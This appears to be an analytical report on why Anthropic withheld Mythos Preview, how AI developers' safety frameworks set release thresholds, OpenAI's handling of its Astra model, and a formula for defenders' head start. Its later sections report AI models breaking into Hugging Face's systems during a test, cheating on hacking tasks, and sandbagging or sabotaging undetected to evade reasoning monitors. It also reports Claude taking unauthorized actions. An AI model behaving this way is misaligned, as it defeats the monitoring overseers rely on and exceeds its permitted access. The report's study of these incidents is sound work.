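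Another find was a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg, a program that many other products use to play and convert video. Automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without detecting the flaw. Carlini and colleagues did not rate it as critical and thought an attacker would struggle to exploit it.

The company's claim to have found "thousands" of serious vulnerabilities is harder to check. Contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed exactly with its severity rating on 89% of them. Carlini and colleagues extrapolated from that sample to the rest. At the time of the announcement, maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential vulnerabilities, so Anthropic could not responsibly publish details of the others.

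### The case for a head start

Anthropic wanted to give defenders time to use the model before attackers had anything like it. Anthropic itself called this "a head start". The argument needs five things to be true:

| Premise | It would be false if |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview gives its users large uplift | People could get similar results from models already on sale |
| The same skill serves attack and defence | A developer could supply the defensive skill without the offensive one |
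| Safeguards are not ready | Existing filters could reliably stop attackers at an acceptable cost to other users |
| Other developers will soon match the model | A rival already had an equal, or none would have one for years |
| Defenders can use the interval | Flaws were found faster than people could repair them and install the repairs |

The evidence of uplift is strong for exploits and much weaker for finding flaws. Epoch AI combined about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which measure exploitation, and placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out later in April, was about three months ahead. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a working one by morning. This anecdote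 is worrying, although engineers at an AI company are not typical beginners.

Older models, however, were already good at finding flaws. Carlini and colleagues advised defenders without access to Mythos Preview to start with Opus 4.6, which had found serious vulnerabilities almost everywhere they looked. AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws that Anthropic had showcased. Recognising a flaw is easier once someone else has found it, so this doesn't show that those models would have found the flaws in a large program. Better evidence comes from curl, a widely used and heavily audited tool for transferring data, in which Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. The project's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found problems "to any particular higher or more advanced degree" than earlier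 tools.

Glasswing's partners found many more flaws than before, but they also had $100 million in credits to spend on searching. Epoch AI could not tell how much of the increase came from the better model and how much from the extra searching.

An attacker needs a working exploit, while a defender can often repair a flaw without one. If Mythos Preview is a great advance in writing exploits and a modest one in finding flaws, Anthropic had good reason to keep it from the public, but its partners may have gained less from it than the announcement suggests. Its ability to write exploits still helped them, because a working exploit proves that a flaw is real and shows how serious it is, which saves people from chasing false reports. Epoch AI thought this was probably how Mythos Preview helped defenders most.

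Opus 4.6 could find and repair flaws but was nearly unable to exploit them, though Anthropic had not designed it that way. Carlini and colleagues say that they did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits either. The skill came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, which also made the model better at writing patches. A developer that wants the repairs must therefore either accept the exploits or block them with safeguards.

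Anthropic had partly built such safeguards. Its classifiers could already detect suspicious security work, and it planned to block the worst of that work in future general releases. It wanted to try the new safeguards first on an upcoming Opus model, which posed less risk if they failed. A cruder filter that refused nearly all security requests might have been possible in April. It would have annoyed many customers, as Fable 5's filters did in June, but would have let everyone else use the model sooner. The premise is therefore partly a judgement about how many false positives customers should have to accept.

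Anthropic predicted in April that it would "not be long" before capabilities like Mythos Preview's spread. In May, Cheng and colleagues expected models at the same level to be widely available within 6 to 12 months. According to Epoch AI, GPT-5.5 was very close to an early version of Mythos Preview on security tests but clearly weaker than the version Anthropic gave to its partners. That leaves a gap of months, which is long enough to repair many flaws, but programs that hospitals or factories rarely update may stay exposed for much longer.

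The least certain premise in April was that defenders would make use of the interval. Anthropic's disclosure rules allow up to 135 days between reporting a flaw and publishing the details, so maintainers told of a flaw on the day of the announcement could have had until 20 August to fix it. But there were signs that the work could go faster. In May, Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) described how the company had fixed an unprecedented number of hidden security bugs with the help of Mythos Preview and other models.

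Suppose the software behind a town library's website had one of these flaws. A partner with Mythos Preview might find it in an afternoon. The software's maintainer then has to check the report and write a patch, and each library that uses the software has to install it. The head start protects a library only if all of this happens before a thief gets a comparable model. That protection also depends on the partners keeping their accounts and their lists of unrepaired flaws secure, since a thief who stole such a list wouldn't need a model to find them.

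### What the safety policy did not require

Anthropic wrote in a footnote in the system card that its decision to withhold Mythos Preview "does not stem from Responsible Scaling Policy requirements". That policy is the company's safety framework, which links dangerous capabilities to safeguards. Anthropic also concluded that catastrophic risks from the model remained low.

The policy covers only the most severe harms, such as threats to humanity's existence or the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. The system card goes through four sources of such harm:

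- For chemical and biological weapons of known types, Anthropic judged the risk very low but not negligible, given its safeguards.
- It judged the risk from new types of these weapons low, with substantial uncertainty, even if it had released the model to everyone.
- It judged the risk that the model would itself act against people's intentions very low, though higher than for earlier models.
- It did not think the model could dramatically speed up research in fields such as AI or weapons development, but was less confident of this than for any previous model.

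Computer crime is not on the list. Anthropic could therefore believe, without contradiction, that a general release would lead to many more attacks on hospitals, banks and companies but would not cause a catastrophe of the kind the policy covers.

Anthropic has a second definition of "catastrophic" in its Frontier Compliance Framework, a separate document it uses for legal compliance. That definition covers a foreseeable and material risk of more than 50 deaths in one incident, or of $1 billion in financial damage. A large cyberattack could easily meet it, so the low rating in the system card is weak evidence of whether attackers with Mythos Preview could have caused a billion-dollar loss. Most of the ratings also depend on the safeguards Anthropic had in place, and only the one for new chemical and biological weapons explicitly considers a general release.

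Critics objected that Anthropic's policy had not governed the decision. The company had written the policy to manage severe risks from its models, but made its most restrictive release decision so far on other grounds. Outsiders who had read the policy in March could not have predicted what Anthropic did in April. If the policy didn't require Anthropic to withhold the model, the company could have put it on general sale without breaking its own rules. It could also change its mind later, or decide differently about a similar model, without having to explain why the rules allowed it.

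In the policy's defence, a minimum standard doesn't stop a company from being more careful than it requires. Employers often take safety measures that the law doesn't demand, which doesn't mean the law has failed. This answers the charge that Anthropic acted inconsistently, but a company under more commercial pressure might do only what its policy requires in its next decision. Anthropic warned in the system card that it expected to need to "raise the bar significantly" to keep risks low, and found it "alarming" that the world was heading towards superhuman systems without stronger safety mechanisms across the industry.

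### Was it publicity?

Several people suspected that Anthropic had commercial reasons for the decision. *Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reports Anthropic's reply that its only motive was safety. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also said that withholding the model hurt the company commercially. Neither statement settles the question, since a company with commercial motives would say the same. But the commercial explanations predict different behaviour, some of which can be checked.

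A developer that calls its model too dangerous to sell gets a lot of free publicity. Critics accused OpenAI of seeking such publicity with GPT-2 in 2019. In June, Low (2026) reposted a comment that Mythos was a real development and Anthropic was right to take it seriously, but that telling people they couldn't have it was also "clever marketing".

If publicity had been the main purpose, Anthropic would have had a reason to exaggerate, and independent test results should have fallen short of its claims, but those on exploits did not. The AI Security Institute found a clear improvement over earlier models, and in ExploitBench, which checked Anthropic's results, no model other than Mythos Preview ran its own code even once under the standard set-up. Skeptics pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of security benchmarks and that its release caused no disaster. According to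 Epoch AI, much of the apparent tie arose because some comparisons used an early version of Mythos Preview and because both models scored near the maximum on some benchmarks. The skeptics have a better case on finding flaws, for the reasons the curl maintainer gave.

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, agreed that calling a model "too dangerous to release" is a great way to create excitement, but thought the caution was warranted here. He looked up the OpenBSD fix, which the project had published on 25 March, and confirmed that the surrounding code was 27 years old. He also quoted maintainers of Linux and curl who had recently seen AI-written security reports change from nonsense into real findings, which suggested that the trend went beyond one company's advertising.

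Anthropic gave outsiders a way to check some of its other claims later. For many flaws that it could not yet describe, it published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a document. Anyone who later sees the document can recalculate the hash and confirm that Anthropic had written the document by April. This can reveal whether Anthropic was bluffing, but only after it releases the documents, and it can't show how serious a flaw is.

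Anthropic clearly benefited from the publicity and may have welcomed it. But publicity does not fully explain the decision, because the model really could write exploits, and that would have been a reason for caution even if nobody had written about it.

### Was it a shortage of chips?

The capacity explanation has better evidence, some of it from Anthropic. In the draft it accidentally exposed, the company called Mythos "a large, compute-intensive model" that was very expensive to serve, as The Information reported. Anthropic also wrote that it would have to make the model "much more efficient before any general release". The company was also struggling to keep its existing products online as demand grew.

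In a note to investors seen by Bloomberg, OpenAI cited the analyst Ben Thompson's suggestion that a shortage of computing power may have influenced Anthropic's decision to limit the release of Claude Mythos Preview, according to The Edge Singapore. OpenAI had an obvious interest in repeating this claim about its competitor, because the same note promoted OpenAI's own larger supply of computing power.

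A company short of chips should charge a high price, limit the number of users and widen access once the model becomes cheaper to run. Anthropic did all three. In June it charged less than half as much for the model's successor, Mythos 5. The timing fits the draft's plan to make the model more efficient before widening access, though a lower price doesn't prove that running costs fell.

Other features of Glasswing make less sense as a response to scarcity. Anthropic could have sold the model to anyone at $125 per million output tokens, or at whatever higher price brought demand down to its capacity. It could have set usage limits, as it did for subscribers when Fable 5 came out. Instead it offered participants up to $100 million of free use, enough for 800 billion output tokens at the later price. And if a shortage of chips were the only problem, Anthropic would have had no reason to let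 a bank use its tokens to look for vulnerabilities but not to write reports.

At the end of April, Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more organisations access to Mythos, bringing the total to roughly 120. The White House objected on grounds of security and computing power, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Officials, including the presidential adviser David Sacks, believed that Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, as The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access* reports.

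When asked about 70 more organisations, Anthropic replied that "Compute is not a constraint", in a statement quoted in Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). This doesn't contradict the draft, because a company can have enough chips for 120 approved users but far too few for the millions who use its ordinary products.

Capacity was therefore probably a second reason, alongside safety, against a general release in April, and might have delayed one even if the model had been harmless. But a capacity shortage doesn't explain why Anthropic chose organisations that maintain important software, or why it limited them to security work. Thompson later moved some way towards Anthropic's position. After using Fable 5, he wrote in Stratechery's *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower* that he could "certainly buy the case" that the cautious roll-out had been justified.

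### Copying and large customers

A model that few people can use is also harder to copy. AIChief published the argument that leading developers had become stricter about distillation because it threatens their business. Anthropic had publicly accused Chinese companies of trying to copy its models and was working with Google and OpenAI to identify and block such attempts.

If preventing copying had been the main motive, Anthropic would have vetted its customers and waited for a way to detect copying before it sold the model widely. Fable 5 did launch with a distillation filter alongside its other filters, which is consistent with that motive. But Anthropic sold its Opus models to the public throughout this period, and competitors could copy those too. The motive also doesn't explain why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to security work. A trusted bank that used the model to write software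 would be no more likely to copy it than one that used it to look for flaws.

This explanation also partly overlaps with Anthropic's own, because a distilled copy without safeguards would end the defenders' head start. Outsiders cannot tell whether the company was protecting that head start or its revenue, since it would take the same precautions for either reason.

The same article suggested that selective release helps developers make their offers to large companies more attractive. OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, made a harsher charge in a staff memo about winning business customers. According to The Decoder, she accused Anthropic, an OpenAI rival, of building its story on fear, restriction, and the belief that "a small group of elites" should be in charge of AI.

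The list of launch partners partly supports the charge. Most are among the richest companies in the world. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services, and Anthropic had recently made deals with Amazon, Google and Broadcom for more computing capacity. A small company that competes with one of the partners had to secure its software without the model.

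But many of these companies also make the operating systems, browsers, chips and network equipment that most people depend on. A programme to repair the most widely used software would have had to include several of them, whatever they paid Anthropic. Anthropic gave this reason itself, writing that the partners' systems make up "a very large portion of the world's shared cyberattack surface". It also included the Linux Foundation and let maintainers of open-source software apply, although many of them could never become large customers. Google competes with Anthropic in selling AI models, and a company mainly interested in rewarding customers would have little reason to give a competitor its best model.

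JPMorganChase is a more doubtful case. The bank is important to the economy, but few outsiders run its software. Anthropic could reply that an attack on a large bank would harm millions of people. To test the charge properly, one would compare the organisations that got access with similar ones that didn't, and check whether spending on Claude explains the difference. Anthropic's announcement names the launch partners but not the 40 or so other organisations, so outsiders can't make that comparison from it.

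As with copying, the limits on use count against the commercial explanation. Anthropic advertised Mythos Preview as the best model yet at a range of coding tasks. Large customers would have paid well to use it for those tasks, but the terms of Glasswing did not allow that.

### The release of a safeguarded version

On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic put Fable 5, a model as capable as Mythos Preview, on general sale. Fable 5's filters blocked most of the security work that had worried Anthropic, and Mythos 5 still went only to approved users, so the release does not show that Mythos Preview was less dangerous than Anthropic had thought.

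The release fits Anthropic's announcement in April that it eventually wanted to let people use models of this class at scale, once it had safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. This counts in the company's favour, since someone inventing an excuse doesn't usually specify in advance what would remove it. The decision also did limited harm to everyone else, because people who wanted the model for programming or research had to wait only nine weeks.

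The timing doesn't help much in choosing between the explanations, though, because they all predict a general release within months. A company short of chips would also have released the model once it needed fewer chips to run. One that wanted publicity would have sold the model while people were still talking about it, and one that feared copying would have waited until its distillation filter was ready. A public release of Mythos Preview without security filters would have been more informative, because it would have been very hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account.

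Within days of the launch, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials about the jailbreak of Fable 5, PBS reported. The incident showed that the filters had a gap, which might suggest that Anthropic was right to wait in April and should have waited past June. But it didn't show that anyone had reached the abilities for which Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview, because older models could write the same exploit.

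## The rules that decide when a model is held back

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview for reasons that its safety framework didn't cover. Developers write these frameworks to decide in advance how capable a model may become before they must add safeguards, delay its release or stop building it. OpenAI had its hardest case so far under its framework in August 2026, when an unreleased model called Astra came close to the highest threshold for cyberattack capability. By then, Anthropic had dropped the strictest part of its own policy.

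### From a test result to a decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is meant to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three abilities that could plausibly lead to such harm: developing biological and chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and doing research that speeds up AI development. An ability is tracked only if it can be measured and the harm wasn't already possible with older tools. The harm must also be immediate or irreversible.

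OpenAI then describes two levels of each ability. In cybersecurity, a model is "High" if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and exploitation of vulnerabilities that matter in practice. It is "Critical" if it can write working zero-day exploits of every severity for many hardened, important systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. A model that finds the missing check on the library's website is far below both levels, because the site has hardly any defences.

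Attackers may get past a model's safeguards, so OpenAI tests a version that almost never refuses, with the best available tools and settings. A model that reaches the preset score on an automated test may have crossed a threshold, and experts can then look more closely. Because people keep finding better ways to use a model after its release, OpenAI treats the results as a minimum estimate of what the model can do.

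OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence and judges whether a model has crossed a threshold; the decision isn't triggered automatically by a score. A model that reaches the High threshold needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, even if OpenAI never plans to sell it. The group reviews a report on the safeguards and can recommend release, more testing or stronger protection. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision, overseen by a committee of the board, so the company that would earn money from the release also judges the tests and the safeguards.

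### How three companies treat cyberattacks

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses a similar sequence but has one threshold for cyberattacks. A model reaches it if it gives attackers enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional harm on a severe scale. The company also sets a lower warning level so that it can prepare before a model reaches the threshold. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the warning level in 2025, but Google judged that it had not reached the threshold.

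Anthropic's policy had no separate threshold for cyberattacks when the company decided to withhold Mythos Preview.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber threshold | High and Critical | None of its own (April 2026) | One threshold, with a lower warning level |
| What follows | Safeguards before release if High, and during development if Critical | An assessment of the model's overall risk | A written case that the safeguards are adequate |
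| Who decides | Company leadership, with oversight by a board committee | Company leadership | Internal governance councils |

All three companies have rewritten their rules. OpenAI used to rule out releasing any model above "medium" risk, but it dropped that limit, Fortune (2025) reported. The limit applied to the risk that remained after safeguards, so the change was smaller than it sounds. But the new rule replaces a named risk level with a vaguer test of whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk.

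OpenAI can also lower its requirements without rewriting them. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own. It must first confirm that this has happened and conclude that relaxing its safeguards wouldn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

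The law mildly restricts such changes. California requires large AI developers to publish their frameworks. They can still loosen them, but they must publish and justify any important change within 30 days. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) issued a separate document explaining how its practices fit the Californian and European rules.

### Astra reaches the highest level

On 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra. It announced this the next day in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), after only a few days of testing. It had rated all its earlier models High at most. OpenAI was already tightening its security because, a few weeks before, other OpenAI models had broken into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a test.

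The framework requires OpenAI to "halt further development" of a Critical model until the company has specified adequate safeguards. With Astra, OpenAI paused only the internal activities that fell short of stricter new controls. Those controls included isolated test environments, limited access to networks and tools, stronger protection for the model's weights, and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent.

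OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gave more detail on 18 August. It reported that after the Hugging Face incident, the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release. The company's largest planned run was still on hold, as were many other jobs involving Astra, though some Astra training already met the new requirements. Monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. If staff couldn't establish within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false, they were expected to pause the activity.

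By 1 September OpenAI had more evidence. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. Mythos Preview had run its own code in 21 of 41 cases on the same benchmark. Astra might have seen some of the answers during training, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws in the same engine that had become public only that summer. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best model on sale at the time, and used far fewer tokens. During the test, Astra also found and used two zero-days.

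Experts also tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system. It built an attack that escaped the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the computer as soon as the browser opened a file. Anthropic's Firefox test in April had left out the sandbox. Astra also combined several flaws in the operating system to give an ordinary user's account full control.

OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical. The published evidence indicates a very strong model, but the definition refers to exploits "of all severity levels" in "many" hardened systems, and nobody has specified how many counts as "many". A company determined to avoid the label could have argued that one browser and one operating system weren't enough. OpenAI accepted the label, along with the delay and the cost of the safeguards. The label may also have had some commercial value. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber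 features* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI sees sales to security teams as a crucial source of revenue.

### How Astra reached general release

The same post that called Astra Critical also said its safeguards were sufficient for release. Two days later, on 3 September, OpenAI put the model on general sale as GPT-6 Astra, 27 days after the first warning.

OpenAI held back some of the model's capabilities. It released a standard version that refuses advanced security work, including proof-of-concept exploits such as the library's ten-line program. At first only a small group of testers could use the model for such work. OpenAI planned to extend this access through Daybreak Blue, but by December an organisation also needed Red approval.

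The safeguards had to stop criminals from misusing Astra and stop the model from attacking anyone on its own. OpenAI trained the model to refuse harmful requests more reliably to reduce misuse. In tests with known kinds of jailbreak, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The finished product also uses classifiers and account monitoring, and the model refuses a wider range of requests from accounts that OpenAI considers risky.

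To check the model's own conduct, OpenAI gave it very hard hacking tasks and left open a tempting way to cheat by attacking the systems around the test. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to cheat this way in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. This is encouraging, but OpenAI had modelled the test on the Hugging Face incident, a failure it was working hard to prevent. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

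Another result counted against release. OpenAI's monitors partly rely on reading the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling this text and less likely to put incriminating information in it. When testers told the model to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests and sometimes carry out sabotage without being detected. Under the framework, the safeguards for a High or Critical model must hold up against any such ability that testing reveals. OpenAI decided that they did, mainly because the evasion had happened under instruction and Astra otherwise behaved better than its predecessor. That may well be right, but OpenAI based the decision on a judgement about the model's motives rather than a comparison with a threshold.

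The order of events also made the rule easier to satisfy. The framework requires a halt when a model is Critical and lacks sufficient safeguards. While OpenAI couldn't rule out that Astra was Critical but hadn't confirmed it, it could keep training the model under stricter controls. When it made the finding official, it also announced that the safeguards were ready, so it never publicly had a Critical model without sufficient safeguards.

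OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. It was still rewriting the document in mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). The 2025 version set no standard for Critical safeguards, so the company had to work one out while a valuable model was still unreleased. On 28 September, with Astra already on sale, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to document a training run's safety before continuing it, but OpenAI was still writing the framework that would make this a rule.

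The framework still led OpenAI to warn the public early, pay for extensive monitoring and delay a product by some weeks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official who said the company had told the administration voluntarily. But whether a model had crossed a threshold did not predict how long customers would wait. OpenAI took less than a month to release a model that had crossed its highest threshold, while Anthropic took nine weeks to offer the public a model like Mythos Preview, which had crossed no threshold.

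### Anthropic gives up fixed levels

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally used numbered AI Safety Levels, modelled on the safety levels of biology laboratories. Each level set out the safeguards needed for a model with a particular dangerous ability. In May 2025, Anthropic applied the third level to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make biological or chemical weapons. The company had promised to pause development if it couldn't provide the required safeguards. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* describes that promise as the policy's core commitment.

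On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy removed the company's commitment to pause. According to *The pause Anthropic deleted*, an anonymous and hostile essay, Anthropic would now pause only if its leadership believed both that the company was ahead in the AI race and that the danger was material. Much of what had been a hard commitment became a goal in a published plan. In the new policy, Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while less careful ones went ahead, that "could result in a world that is less safe."

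Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview, the company's strongest model until then, on the same day that its firmest promise ended. This doesn't show that one event caused the other, since a company takes months to rewrite such a policy.

Anthropic now relies less on fixed levels and more on assessing the overall risk from its models. Under the old approach, a model that crossed a threshold needed a particular set of safeguards, however few people used it. An overall assessment considers the model's abilities, users, safeguards and observed behaviour together to estimate how likely a catastrophe is. This can account for dangers that no threshold anticipated, but it also means that worrying findings about a model may not change what the company does.

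In its August 2026 assessment, for example, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that its models would act against people's intentions from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Anthropic was not planning to release an internal model that appeared stronger than Mythos, but it wasn't slowing development in general. Readers could not tell from the report how high the risk would have to go before Anthropic stopped.

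That judgement soon changed. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) contrasted OpenAI's pauses with Anthropic's insistence, days earlier, that its safety measures were good enough that it didn't need to slow down. Two weeks later, Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reported that Anthropic had also paused some training and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job, so Anthropic was again using fixed conditions, on a small scale.

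### The delays of November 2026

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed further delays. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argued that stopping AI development was neither feasible nor desirable, but that companies should slow down enough to develop it safely.

| What Anthropic delayed | Why | For how long |
|---|---|---|
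| Pretraining of its next model | To improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment | At least six weeks, from November to January |
| General release of new frontier models | Its misuse classifiers weren't good enough for more capable models | Until the classifiers improve |
| Full internal deployment of one frontier model | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls | While that work went on |

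Only the pause in general releases keeps finished models from customers. The limit on internal deployment restricted Anthropic's own staff. A delay in pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, affects a model that doesn't exist yet, and customers may not notice for months.

Some news reports conflated these decisions. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, reported a six-week delay to a model's public release and to its use by employees, although the article also quotes the passage that treats the last two decisions separately. The headline of Nolan (2026), *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, likewise suggests that one model was ready for release. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported only the pretraining delay and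 noted that models already on sale were unaffected.

Amodei stressed that no incident had prompted the pretraining delay and said Anthropic would extend it if security and alignment hadn't improved enough by January. More than 100 technical staff moved to safety-related work. Anthropic would also try waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

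Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If the leader is three months ahead, six weeks is nearly half of its lead. But outsiders can't easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. A reader commenting on StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether the company had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that someone inside would expose a fake pause. Outside evaluators to whom Anthropic has given access similar to an employee's, including the research group METR, could probably settle the question if they were free to publish what they found.

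Anthropic's shares rose on the news, so investors didn't treat it as a serious loss. The delay could still be real, because investors may value a reputation for safety or expect the rules to slow every company equally.

### Fixed thresholds or judgement

The main argument for fixed rules is that a company can set a threshold before it knows which product the rule will delay. By the time a model is finished, the company has spent a great deal on it, customers are waiting and rivals are about to release their own. People under that pressure can find reasons to call almost any risk acceptable. A written threshold doesn't remove the pressure, but it gives employees and outsiders a standard to cite. OpenAI's staff, for example, can report suspected breaches of the company's framework and ask for a summary of the test results.

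A threshold is only as reliable as the test used to apply it. Suppose a company considers a model too dangerous if it can break into at least half of all hardened targets, and tests each model on 20 of them. If the company holds back models that score 10 or more, it will miss a model that can break into exactly half of all targets about 41% of the time, by chance. Lowering the cutoff to 8 reduces that to 13%, but it raises the chance of holding back a weaker model, one that can break into 30% of targets, from 5% to 23%. A larger test would help, but expert tests on hardened systems are slow and expensive.

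The wording of a threshold can also set it at the wrong level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, found the High cyber threshold vague and the Critical one extremely high. It pointed out that AI might help human hackers enormously before it automated their work. A threshold can also be missing. Anthropic's policy had none for the danger that led it to withhold Mythos Preview, so the company had to rely on judgement.

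The usual argument against a company binding itself in advance is that if a careful company stops and a careless competitor takes the lead, the world may be no safer. The argument has some force, but any company can make it by pointing to the others, and it assumes that the company making it is the careful one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's standards are far too low and that by racing it encourages others to race. The November delays weaken the argument further, because nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic found that it could delay pretraining for at least six weeks without waiting for anyone else.

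Waiting has drawbacks beyond lost sales. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, reported that OpenAI admitted its limits would block some legitimate work by agencies and businesses trying to repair their systems. A delayed release also gives the public less experience with a technology that its developer keeps improving in private. *Beware delaying public deployment* argues both sides. A long gap between internal and public models could give defenders the largest possible advantage, if the developer is disciplined enough to maintain it. But if the worst dangers will come from technologies that much stronger AI invents later, it may matter more that society as a whole has adapted to AI, and delay makes that harder.

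Neither fixed thresholds nor judgement works well alone. A bad threshold is visible, whereas a bad judgement may stay hidden until something goes wrong. Critics complained about OpenAI's threshold more than a year before Astra reached it. It therefore seems better to keep fixed thresholds as a minimum and allow judgement only to make the response stricter. Anthropic's treatment of Mythos Preview fits that pattern. OpenAI's treatment of Astra fits it less well, because the threshold was fixed but the company chose the standard for safeguards after the model had come close to that threshold.

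A minimum that applied to every developer would also address most of the worry about competition, and Amodei now wants the law to set one. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that he proposed blocking the training or deployment of models that reach certain thresholds "without corresponding improvements in safety and security". This resembles the promise his company withdrew in February, but would bind its rivals too. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) summarises a similar proposal. OpenAI wants the first shared check to measure how well people can monitor a model, the area in which Astra had got worse, but does not specify the threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass.

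## Whether restricted access helps defenders more than attackers

Holding back a model protects people only if someone uses the time to repair software. Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview in April 2026 to give defenders a head start. By the end of the year, researchers had estimated how far attackers' tools lagged behind, and Anthropic had published some figures on defenders' repairs.

### A formula for the head start

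Suppose defenders get a model that is good at finding flaws. Each month they fix a constant share, r, of the flaws that remain in some body of software. Attackers get an equally good model T months after the defenders did. Users take L months to install a fix, so only the fixes that defenders finish in the first T − L months are in place when attackers catch up. If T is longer than L, the share of the original flaws that attackers can no longer use is

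1 − e^(−r(T − L))

If T is shorter than L, the head start protects nobody.

The table uses L = 2 and r = 0.2, so defenders fix about 18% of the remaining flaws each month. These values are illustrative and were not measured.

| Head start (T) | Fixed and installed | Fixed but not yet installed | Not fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 0% | 33% | 67% |
| 3 months | 18% | 27% | 55% |
| 5 months | 45% | 18% | 37% |
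| 6.5 months | 59% | 13% | 27% |

A head start of six and a half months protects users from over three times as many flaws as one of three months, though it is only slightly more than twice as long. This is because the first two months only make up for the time users take to install fixes. Getting users to install fixes a month sooner has the same benefit as keeping the model from attackers for another month.

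The formula makes several assumptions:

- Defenders can use the model on all of the software. If the approved organisations cover only half of it, the protected share halves.
- All flaws are equally easy to find and equally harmful. In practice defenders find the easy ones first, so r probably falls over time.
- Attackers have no use for the flaws before month T and can use every remaining one immediately afterwards. In practice they have weaker tools before T and still need time after it.
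- Every user installs a fix after the same delay.
- Programmers add no new flaws.
- A published fix gives attackers no help.
- Nobody steals access to the model or a list of unrepaired flaws.

Most of these make the head start look better than it is. For example, suppose half the users install fixes after one month and the other half after six. With a head start of six and a half months, the formula gives 67% for the quick half and 10% for the slow half, an average of 38%. If everyone took three and a half months, the same average delay, it would give 45%.

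### When attackers caught up

Defenders' head start can end when a rival developer sells an equally good model, when someone publishes one for download, or when an attacker gains access to the restricted model.

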